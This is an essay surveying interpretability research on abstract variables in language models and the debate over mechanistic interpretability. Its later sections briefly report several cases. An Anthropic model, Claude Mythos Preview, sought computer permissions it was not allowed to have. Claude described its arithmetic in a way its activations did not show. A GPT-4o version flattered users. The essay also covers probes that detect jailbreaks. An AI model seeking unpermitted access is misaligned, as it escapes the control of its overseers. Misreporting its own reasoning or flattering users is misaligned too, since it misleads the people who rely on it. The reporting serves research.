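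Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later noticed that the overlap also rises with the length of the text, which might have meant that it came from stray activations unrelated to meaning. To test this, they compared the first and last sentences of paragraphs, which are about equally long. Between a paragraph and its translation, the last sentences overlapped more than the first, but between unrelated paragraphs they overlapped less. Jermyn and Gurnee concluded that the model builds a richer representation of the meaning as it processes more of the text.

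Language-independent features strengthen with size in this comparison, but they do not first appear in the larger model. Anthropic mentions earlier research that found hints of shared grammatical mechanisms in smaller models. The cause of the increase is unclear, because two models from one company may differ in training data as well as size. Researchers can study the effect of data more easily in models they train themselves. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages. They found that features were highly similar across languages and that language-specific processing occurred in the later layers.

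### A direction for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true from false statements in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple statements about cities, translations and numbers, and plotted the models' activations along the two directions of greatest variance.

The models differed in how they represented statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the corresponding statements with "smaller". In the 7-billion-parameter model, the statements clustered by surface details such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". A feature for "the first number is bigger" would produce this pattern, since it correlates with truth in one set and falsehood in the other. In the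 70-billion model, true statements separated from false ones along the same direction in both sets.

Because the plots show only the strongest patterns, the variable that seems to appear with size could already exist in the 7-billion-parameter model as a weaker direction for truth, hidden by surface features. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression within the 13-billion-parameter model. Statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions in its early layers, then at right angles, and finally along a common direction in later layers.

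Their steering experiments give a more mixed picture. They took directions from several sets of statements and used them to change how the model labeled Spanish translations. An effect of 0 means that steering did nothing, and 1 means that the model treated false statements as confidently as it normally treats true ones, or the reverse. The directions in this table are average differences between the two classes:

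| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" statements | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The direction from cities worked about equally well in both models. The direction from numbers worked much better in the larger one, which suggests that the directions for truth about numbers and truth about translations were more closely aligned there. So a variable that already existed in the 13-billion-parameter model covered more topics in the 70-billion-parameter model.

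The last row shows why steering results need caution. Its direction came from nonfactual text that ended in a likely or unlikely token, yet it could change what the model labeled as true. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish translations, but they differ in negations. For example, the 70-billion-parameter model considers "France" the likeliest country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", although it makes the sentence false. Probes for likelihood did worse than chance on some sets of this kind, so the models represent something closer to truth than plausibility. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that it could still be a related property, such as what people commonly believe.

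The three models learned from similar amounts of text, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain the difference. General ability might explain it, because larger models are also better at judging whether statements are true. A smaller model trained long enough to judge them as well as a larger one would help separate the effect of size from that of general ability.

### Maps and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted linear probes to the same three models to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people, works and news from their names. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates and dates that the probes accounted for.

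| What the probe predicts | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the US | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Releases of songs, books and films | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

The scores in every row rise steadily with model size. The smallest model already has a good map of the world, and a model with ten times as many parameters has only a slightly better one. The gains are larger for New York, where many of the places are obscure, and for headlines. A larger model that knew more places would produce this result without any new kind of variable.

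The amount of training data seems to matter more than model size here. Gurnee and Tegmark also probed the Pythia models, a family of open models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and got much worse results than with Llama 2. The largest Pythia model is almost as big as the smallest Llama 2 model. They suspect the gap comes from the amount of training text, which was 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 and 300 billion for Pythia.

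A probe can predict the locations of places well even if the model has no map. If the model only records which country each place is in, the probe could learn each country's average latitude and longitude from its own training examples. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left all the places in one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes usually got the direction of the missing country right but not its exact position.

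For the 7-billion-parameter model, the same error rose from 0.071 to 0.170. On this stricter test, the larger model's map of the world was hardly better than the smaller model's.

Even the 7-billion-parameter model uses some of this information. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single unit in it whose activation correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, books and films. Fixing the unit's activation at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous work came out. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later used their data to find curved structures for time and space in the same model.

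### Rules for arbitrary words

Li and Webb took their pattern task from *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which studied it in Llama 3 70B. The model saw two complete patterns made from random words and had to finish a third. It was right 95 percent of the time, and it could not have got the answers from associations between particular words.

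Yang and colleagues traced the answers to three groups of attention heads. Heads in the early layers mark each word as an A or a B according to which other word it matches. Heads in the middle layers predict whether an A or a B comes next. Heads in the later layers find the word that has this role in the unfinished pattern. When Yang and colleagues disabled the most important heads in any group, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. They had to disable almost all of the least important heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

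The A and B signals are good candidates for higher-level variables, since they keep their meaning when the words change. The heads' outputs also contain some information about the particular words, so the signals are not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues studied only one size of model, so we can't tell from their results whether smaller models have the same variables.

Li and Webb's experiments show that at least some of this structure does not require a large model. Their main networks had 86 to 94 million parameters, roughly 800 times fewer than Llama 3 70B, and Li and Webb trained each one only on the pattern task. The flip rate rose from near zero with 200 different training examples to 100 percent with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, increasing the number of rules from two to ten raised the flip rate from 5 to 95 percent.

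They also trained networks while varying the share of words that always played the same role, either A or B. All of these networks solved new problems of the same kind almost perfectly, but the flip rate fell from 98 percent when no words had fixed roles to near zero when all of them did. Networks of the same size with nearly the same scores can therefore differ in whether they have the higher-level variable.

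Architecture mattered much less than data. Li and Webb trained a plain network without attention, with 17 million parameters, and it reached a flip rate of 100 percent in all five runs. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, while the transformer needed about 20,000.

Like Llama 3 70B, the small networks developed early heads that work out the rule, but they applied it by gradually rotating their activations from layer to layer instead of using the larger model's other two groups of heads. Li and Webb suggest that a greater variety of rules might produce the missing heads, but they have not yet tested this.

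### Comparisons within one family

Several studies from 2026 compare models of different sizes from the same family. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) has the clearest example of structure that appears with size. It tested whether a probe could tell which items in a text belong together, as "Bob" and "tall" do in "Alice is friendly and Bob is tall". In Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, the probe did little or no better than chance. It succeeded in models with a billion parameters or more, and further growth made little difference. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so differences in training data do not explain the change.

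Li and Webb, however, found that a plain network with 35 million parameters can learn to link names to attributes when that is its only task, again with a flip rate of 100 percent. So the ability itself doesn't require a billion parameters. As with the invented biographies, a small general language model may do better by using its limited capacity for other things.

Steering mostly gets stronger with size or shows no trend. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that steering worked for 5 of 23 concepts in the smallest of five Pythia models and 9 in the largest, and that the number leveled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found no detectable trend among Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and steering also worked in five models with 24 to 72 billion. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) found the structure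 a probe needs at every size from 70 million parameters up, and found no consistent relationship between a model's size and how far its concept directions rotated between layers.

*Planning or Improvisation?* looked for planning in open models. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses a rhyme before writing a line, and that they could change the line by changing the planned word. In the Qwen3 family, the effect of such interventions did not rise steadily with size. For rhymes in "-teen", it was about 50-fold in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 16-fold in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

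A concept's representation can also be harder to identify in a larger model. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models tend to concentrate simpler visual concepts in fewer layers but spread abstract ones over more of them. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that some directions reversed their meaning during a conversation in Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, while the 4-billion-parameter model showed little reliable change. A fixed direction for a concept would therefore describe the smallest model better than the two larger ones. The paper cautions that the smallest model may just be worse at following a conversation.

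General ability could explain other differences too. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, found that abstract structure appeared in a model's activations when the model made the right kind of inference. If the structure accompanies success at the task, larger models will show it more often simply because they succeed more often. The structure could still be the reason they succeed, but comparisons of size alone cannot establish whether it leads to success or the reverse.

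### A game board in a small network

OthelloGPT, a small transformer, shows that higher-level variables can form without any increase in scale. Researchers trained it on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board. Krakauer and colleagues report that it nevertheless formed an internal representation of the board. Later work, which Gurnee and Tegmark cite, found that linear probes could read this representation.

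The board position is a natural coarse-grained variable. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and the position and whose turn it is determine which moves are legal. A network that tracks the position can discard the order of the moves.

Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence incomplete, and they see only weak evidence that the network relies on its board model to predict legal moves. Gurnee and Tegmark, by contrast, call the board-game networks the clearest evidence that predicting the next token can produce a model of the world. Krakauer and colleagues also cite a study that found the supposed board model to be a large "bag of heuristics". A made-up example of such a heuristic is "if the last move was C4 and D4 was white, mark D4 as black". A network could track most positions using many rules like this without learning the general rule for capturing a line.

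An effective theory needs compact variables and compact rules, and OthelloGPT may have only the compact variables. A board of 64 squares, each black, white or empty, is a short summary of the network's activations, but a list of all the special cases the network uses to update that board could be nearly as complicated as the network itself. The probes would give the same result either way, because they decode the board without testing how the network updates it.

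Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic is similarly untidy. Lindsey and colleagues found that it adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses something like a memorized table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, but they found no such step in its activations. Someone looking only for a carried digit would have missed the variables the model does use.

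These variables are still more general than a list of answers. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model's arithmetic combines reusable parts with memorized cases, so it falls between a compact rule and a table.

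### When a higher level predicts better

Some researchers try to detect higher-level variables with information theory, without guessing what the variables stand for. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If B is the result of a fair coin toss and A reveals it, the mutual information is one bit.

A higher-level variable can never predict its own future better than a complete description of the lower level can, because anyone with that description can calculate the variable. A measure on which the higher level scores higher must therefore change the comparison in some way. In 2013, Erik Hoel and colleagues changed it by giving every state at a given level the same chance of being the starting point.

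In a system with four states, suppose that each of the first three leads at random to one of those three, and the fourth always leads to itself. If we start equally often in each state, the starting state gives 0.81 bits of information about the next one. We can then group the first three states into one called A and call the fourth B. Each group always leads to itself, so if we start equally often in A and B, the starting group gives one full bit about the next. The higher level gives more information only because we now start in B half the time instead of a quarter of the time. With the original frequencies, both levels would give 0.81 bits.

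Fernando Rosas and colleagues proposed a different comparison in 2020. They compare the higher-level variable V with the individual parts of the system, taken one at a time:

Ψ = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ I(X_t^i; V_{t+1})

Here V_t is the variable's current value, V_{t+1} is its next value and X_t^i is the current state of part i. Suppose a system has two units that are each 0 or 1, and V records whether they differ. At every step the units take new random values, but V stays the same. Either unit alone gives no information about V, so the sum is zero. The current value of V determines its next value, so Ψ is one bit. If Ψ is above zero, the variable predicts its future in a way that the separate parts do not.

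A negative Ψ is inconclusive. In the mean-field magnet at T = 0.5, V can be defined as the direction of the magnetization, up or down. Each spin agrees with V 98 percent of the time and so gives about 0.86 bits of information about it. For 100 spins the sum is 86 bits, while V itself can supply at most one, so Ψ is about −85. The magnetization is still an excellent higher-level variable. Ψ is negative because the spins all carry the same information and the sum counts it 100 times.

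Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, used Ψ to follow a network during training. The network had 500 units with fixed random connections, and training adjusted only a layer that compressed their activity into ten numbers. The network was trained to predict the next point in the path of a chaotic system, such as the Lorenz equations from weather research, from these ten numbers. Rajpal and Goodman took V to be the three directions in which the numbers varied most, and added a correction to Ψ for information that pairs of units share.

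They distinguish two kinds of emergent compression. In state-space compression, a few variables predict their own future better than the separate units do, and Ψ measures this. In parameter-space compression, networks with different underlying settings arrive at the same representation. They measure this as

Λ = 1 − I(θ; F(V)) / I(θ; F(X))

where θ stands for the settings, such as how strongly the units respond to input. F(V) is a summary of the learned representation, and F(X) is a summary of the activity of the 500 units. Both amounts of information leave out what the input and the starting weights already determine. If the units' activity reveals 2 bits about the settings and the representation reveals only 0.1, Λ is 0.95. A value of 1 means that the representation carries no detectable trace of the settings.

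The two kinds of compression developed at different times. Λ rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 and was halfway there after about 8 passes through the training data. Ψ fell for about the first 10 passes, then recovered, and was halfway through its rise after about 40. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the representation first becomes independent of the details of the network and then takes on the structure of the task.

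They checked this by training other networks on scrambled targets, such as the correct points in random order. Λ still rose to about 0.85, but Ψ fell and never recovered. So networks can become more alike, as measured by Λ, without learning anything useful about how the system changes over time. The later rise in Ψ depends on learning the task.

Ψ remained negative throughout, so it never met its own criterion for establishing that a higher-level variable had emerged. Only its change during training is informative. Λ has a different weakness, because F(V) measures only how much the representation reveals about the true state of the chaotic system. Two networks could have the same F(V) while encoding that state in quite different ways. All the networks had 500 units, so the experiment shows how compression develops during training but not whether larger networks compress more.

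## The argument against understanding networks from their parts

Much of the evidence for abstract variables in language models comes from mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a trained network by finding its features and the circuits that connect them. Some critics draw on Anderson to argue that this research works at the wrong level. They say that networks are complex systems, which need their own concepts, and that taking a network apart is therefore a poor way to understand it.

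### Representation engineering

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) cites "More Is Different" for the view that nobody can explain complex phenomena simply from the bottom up. It proposes studying representations, which are patterns of activity across many units, instead of individual units and their connections. The approach comes from a school of neuroscience that explains thinking by the joint activity of large populations of neurons.

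To find how a model represents a concept such as truthfulness, they give it texts that differ in truthfulness and ask it to consider how truthful each one is. They record the activations and look for the direction along which these vary most. They can use that direction as a probe, or add it to the activations to steer the model. One test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, choosing answers by this direction scored 70 percent, compared with 59 percent for the better of two ways of scoring the model's own outputs. The gain was 26 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model but only 4 for the 13-billion-parameter one.

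Zou and colleagues write that representation engineering is not applied mechanistic interpretability, just as biology is not applied chemistry. They accept that human psychology follows in principle from the chemistry of the brain, and a computer program from its machine-level instructions, but they think these lower levels are seldom useful for studying psychology or programs. They also want research at both levels, with "staircases" between them, so their position is milder than the comparison with biology suggests.

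### The argument at its strongest

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote that paper, went further with Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Their argument has three parts:

1. **Complexity.** A network has a huge number of components with weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain behavior neuron by neuron. Researchers should likewise begin with a network's higher-level properties.
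2. **Compression.** The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, whereas people can work with an explanation of about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably replace the model with a far smaller one.
3. **Rare cases.** A short explanation keeps the common patterns and drops the exceptions. Much of a network's complexity deals with cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often the dangerous ones.

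Hendrycks and Hiscott add that people cannot fully explain their own decisions either. A driver often cannot say why they picked one parking space over the next. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that funders should spend less on mechanistic interpretability and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

The point about rare cases is the strongest. If an explanation correctly predicts 99.99 percent of a model's responses, and the model answers a billion requests a day, the explanation will be wrong about 100,000 responses every day, and the harmful ones may be among them.

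They also point to the poor record of past attempts to explain networks. For example, researchers once used saliency maps to mark the parts of a picture that mattered to a network's decision. A 2020 study found that the maps hardly changed when some of the network's layers contained random values, so they cannot have shown much about what the network had learned. Two of their other examples concern large language models.

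### A circuit in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Google DeepMind's Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. They first compared three sizes of the model on an exam with four options per question, where guessing scores 25 percent:

| Parameters | Scored by letter | Scored by text of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
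| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had learned some of the answers but could not match them to their letters. Only the largest model could pick the right letter, even on questions that required no knowledge and just asked which option repeated a given word fragment. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the skill appeared late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because the skill is hard to learn.

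The largest model has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one block of ordinary units, or 5,200 components. Each component adds directly to the scores for the next token. Lieberum and colleagues found that 45 of them supplied 80 percent of the total contribution to the correct letter's score. To check this, they ran the model on one question but replaced the activations of these 45 components with those from another question that had a different answer. The model then mostly chose the letter that was correct for the other question.

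The most interesting of the 45 were "correct letter" heads. Earlier heads collect information from the text of the right answer. The correct letter heads use it to find the matching letter, by comparing a query with a key for each letter, and then make that letter more probable. Lieberum and colleagues reduced these queries and keys to three numbers each without making the heads any worse. The numbers seemed to encode a position in a list, such as "second item".

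They tested this interpretation by changing the format. Replacing line breaks with periods or semicolons, or removing the introductory sentence, made no significant difference. When random letters replaced A, B, C and D, the three-number description recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself performed badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

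Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the components did worse when the format changed "just slightly". The criticism is fair for random letters, where the explanation was clearly incomplete. But it leaves out the changes that made no difference, and the numbered labels are weak evidence against the explanation because the model itself also failed at the task with them. Their complaint about the effort required is stronger. They describe the project as months of intensive work, and Lieberum and colleagues agree that finding circuits by hand is very laborious.

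### Sparse autoencoders

Single units in a network usually respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if few of them are active at once (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

Suppose a layer with only two activations has to represent three features. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, the activations are (1, 0), and measuring them along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative values with zero leaves just the first feature. If the first two features are both active, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and each feature appears at half strength. The scheme works well only when features rarely occur together.

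A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It turns the activations x into a much longer list a, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from the list:

a = φ(Wx + b) and x̂ = Va

Here W, b and V are learned weights and φ sets weak values to zero. Training keeps x̂ close to x while penalizing the number of nonzero entries in a. Researchers hope each entry of a will stand for one recognizable feature.

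Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether such features were useful for detecting users who intend harm. They trained detectors on the activations of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using 4,046 prompts, and tested them on 3,850 prompts of different kinds. These included new jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards, and harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

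They scored each detector by how often it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one. An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. A detector that used one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training prompts. One with about 20 features handled familiar kinds of prompt well but was clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe on the rebuilt activations x̂ also did worse, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

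Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful features would carry over to new prompts better than a probe that could pick up any accidental pattern. In March 2025, this result and other negative ones led their team to give less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because Smith and colleagues had used them to help clean the data. The autoencoders' features showed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a detector might have learned to look for question marks. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods can catch such problems too. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their autoencoders had learned the features badly or whether harmful intent is not a simple combination of features.

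The winning probe is close to what Zou and colleagues recommend, so the experiment supports their approach for concepts that researchers can name and label in advance. It provides little evidence about how the model detects harm. As *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* notes, such results also matter less to people who use autoencoders only to discover features they had not thought to look for.

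### How far Anderson supports the critics

Anderson was pessimistic about deriving a system's behavior from its laws, but he encouraged researchers to start from the behavior and work down. Lieberum and colleagues did this when they started from Chinchilla's known ability to answer multiple-choice questions and looked for the components responsible. The term "bottom-up" obscures the difference between these approaches. Zou and colleagues use it for explanations whose units are small, whereas Anderson doubted explanations that begin with the laws of the parts.

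The comparison with tracing molecules is also inexact, because features and circuits are already above the level of weights. Sparse autoencoder features and representations of truthfulness are both directions across thousands of activations. Sharkey and colleagues count the work of Zou and colleagues as mechanistic interpretability. The two approaches differ on how large the units should be and whether researchers choose the concepts in advance.

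Interpretability researchers agree that networks are complex. In a joint report on Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations compare AI models to living organisms, whose mechanisms also develop without anyone programming them. Biologists study whole organisms, but they also study cells and genes.

If the compression argument is sound, it counts against representation engineering too. A direction in the largest Llama 2 model has 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. The model's weights take up about 140 gigabytes, nearly nine million times as much. If a short summary must lose the rare cases, a single direction for truthfulness will lose them as well.

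A short explanation of how a network works does not imply that a much smaller model could replace it, because the explanation may leave out the information the network stores. A Hopfield network of 10,000 units can store 1,000 random patterns, which contain ten million bits of information that cannot be compressed. Yet a few equations for the overlaps between the network's state and the stored patterns predict how well it will recall them. Similarly, a model may use a short procedure to choose an answer and still need billions of weights to store the facts it chooses among.

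Rare cases are still a problem, but they affect every summary of a complicated system, including a score on a behavioral test. A method that shows where its own description fails has an advantage in handling them.

Zou and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on complexity in general. Networks often keep working after researchers remove whole layers, which Zou and colleagues consider incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. This resilience may only mean that networks contain spare parts. An airliner can fly with one of its two engines shut down, and engineers still explain its flight by its engines. The finding does weaken the most obvious experiment, disabling a component to see what changes, because other components may compensate. In Chinchilla, the two components with the largest direct effects on the answer had much smaller effects once Lieberum and colleagues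 included the resulting changes in the rest of the model.

### Whether researchers have the right parts

A better objection is that nobody knows what the proper parts of a network are. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads, like single units, perform several unrelated functions, and that a representation may be spread over several layers. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to find more natural parts, but they discard a lot of information. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

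Making the autoencoder larger reduces the error, but at the extreme it would have a separate feature for every piece of training data, and such a list explains nothing. The features also depend on the autoencoder's training text. Autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have one. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no satisfactory formal definition of a feature.

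Anderson's essay applies more naturally to this problem. Nuclear physicists had the fundamental laws they needed before they thought of a football-shaped nucleus, and interpretability researchers may be missing a similar concept. Researchers can sometimes find such concepts. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The network used Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood this method only after they had taken the network apart.

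### Explaining one prompt at a time

Even correct explanations of single answers may not add up to an account of the whole model. Attribution graphs, the most detailed explanations that researchers have produced for large language models, illustrate the problem. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one in four steps:

1. They train a set of features to reproduce what the model's ordinary units do. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to every later layer. This device is called a cross-layer transcoder.
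2. For a particular prompt, they fix the attention patterns and add error terms, so that the features and error terms together give exactly the model's output.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. If a_s is the activation of feature s and w_st the strength of its link to feature t, the contribution is a_s w_st. The input to feature t is the sum of all such contributions.
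4. They remove the features and links that hardly affect the output. This usually cuts the number of features and other nodes tenfold while reducing the behavior explained by 20 percent.

One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for each word's first letter, and these features lead to others that promote "DAG".

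The error terms measure how much the features miss. Without the error terms, the best set of features gave the same next token as an 18-layer test model on only half of a varied set of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues, who applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even their successes capture only a small part of what the model does.

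The original graphs also don't show why attention moves information from one place to another. In the acronym graph, for example, the word "National" has almost no influence, possibly because its main role is to direct attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to explain attention patterns.

A harder problem is that each graph holds for only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare their approximation to a straight line that matches a curve near one point. Drawing many such lines does not reveal the curve's shape between those points. Links that hold between features on every prompt would help connect the graphs, but they are often harder to interpret because features interfere with each other in the weights. Ameisen and colleagues did interpret such links for the addition of small numbers.

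A graph can also give the right output while misrepresenting the steps the model took to reach it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested the method on a small logical network with known workings. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, and the usual penalty on the number of active features encouraged this. The paper reports preliminary signs of similar differences in real language models. In the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, such a graph might connect Dallas directly to Austin even if the model first worked out the state. Lindsey and colleagues' swap of Texas for California guards against such errors because they made the swap in the real model.

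### Ambitious and pragmatic research

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) answers the claim that explanations must become useless as models grow more complex. Potts points out that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than organisms, and biologists have not given up. This is a good reason to keep trying, although full access to a system does not guarantee that a manageable explanation exists.

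Potts also thinks critics overlook the practical benefits of interpretability. Researchers who studied how transformers continue repeated sequences used what they learned to improve other types of language model. But he concedes that he has no success story in AI safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering toward its users, people noticed from its behavior, and developers fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on extensive adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for later.

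Simon and colleagues describe a split in the field between an ambitious camp, which wants a full scientific explanation of networks, and a pragmatic camp, which wants tools for particular problems. Smith and colleagues lean toward the pragmatic side. They are unsure whether a model has a set of "true concepts" to find, and think a decent approximation could be enough to catch a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. The objections about units and single prompts are much more serious for the ambitious camp, because a pragmatic researcher only needs a variable that works for one question, even if it doesn't fit together with all the others.

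Some newer tools don't fit neatly on either side of the dispute. In a 2026 overview, Astral Codex Ten describes Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which calculates how small changes to the activations in a middle layer would affect the chance that the model outputs a given word. Averaging these effects over about a thousand prompts gives a direction for the word. When researchers asked Claude for the currency of the country containing the Eiffel Tower, the direction for "France" was active, although the word didn't appear in the question or the answer. When they replaced that direction with the one for "China", Claude's answer changed to the yuan. These directions are high-level variables, but researchers derive them from the network's own arithmetic, without labeled examples.

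The directions found with the lens typically account for only 6 to 7 percent of the variation in a concept's representation. When researchers disrupted these directions, Claude could still do easy tasks but not hard ones.

Anthropic has also trained language models to describe another model's activations in plain English. These descriptions may be useful for monitoring, but some are guesses, and the model that writes them is as opaque as the one it describes.

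Another result in the overview supports the skeptics. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, sometimes tried to gain computer permissions it was not supposed to have. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active then, so Anthropic's researchers suppressed them. The model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using these features to recognize actions it should avoid. The labels on the features were probably correct, but they did not show how the model would behave without those features.

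### Three levels of study

Simon and colleagues propose studying networks at three levels, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology. The physics is learning mechanics, the theory of training they hope for. The biology is mechanistic interpretability, which should connect the other two levels. The psychology covers a model's abilities, personality and goals. They expect all three to be necessary, because a theory of training cannot by itself explain what a feature means, and interpretability still depends heavily on human judgment.

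The three levels differ from Anderson's hierarchy of sciences because a model's personality is not made of circuits in the straightforward way that a cell is made of molecules. The levels are descriptions of the same network, so linking two of them means showing how the variables in one depend on the variables in the other.

To link physics to biology, a theory of training would have to explain when mechanisms form and what they look like. Simon and colleagues list assumptions that such a theory could test: features are directions, they have identifiable locations, few are active at once, and complicated mechanisms consist of simpler ones. Lavie and colleagues provide a small link of this kind. They predict how much data a copy head needs, and interpretability researchers had already found such heads in language models.

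A link from biology to psychology would have to use a model's features and circuits to predict its behavior in new situations. For example, a direction for honesty may work on every prompt researchers have tried. If they also knew which circuits set that direction, they could look for inputs on which those circuits would fail. This would help with the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

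Chinchilla's correct letter heads are a modest example. At the higher level, the heads use a variable for an item's position in the list. At the lower level, Lieberum and colleagues measured how strongly the activations encode that position. They found a weaker signal for random letters than for A to D, and the weakest for numbers. These measurements help to explain why the higher-level description, which covers what the heads do with an ordinary exam question, stops working when the labels change.
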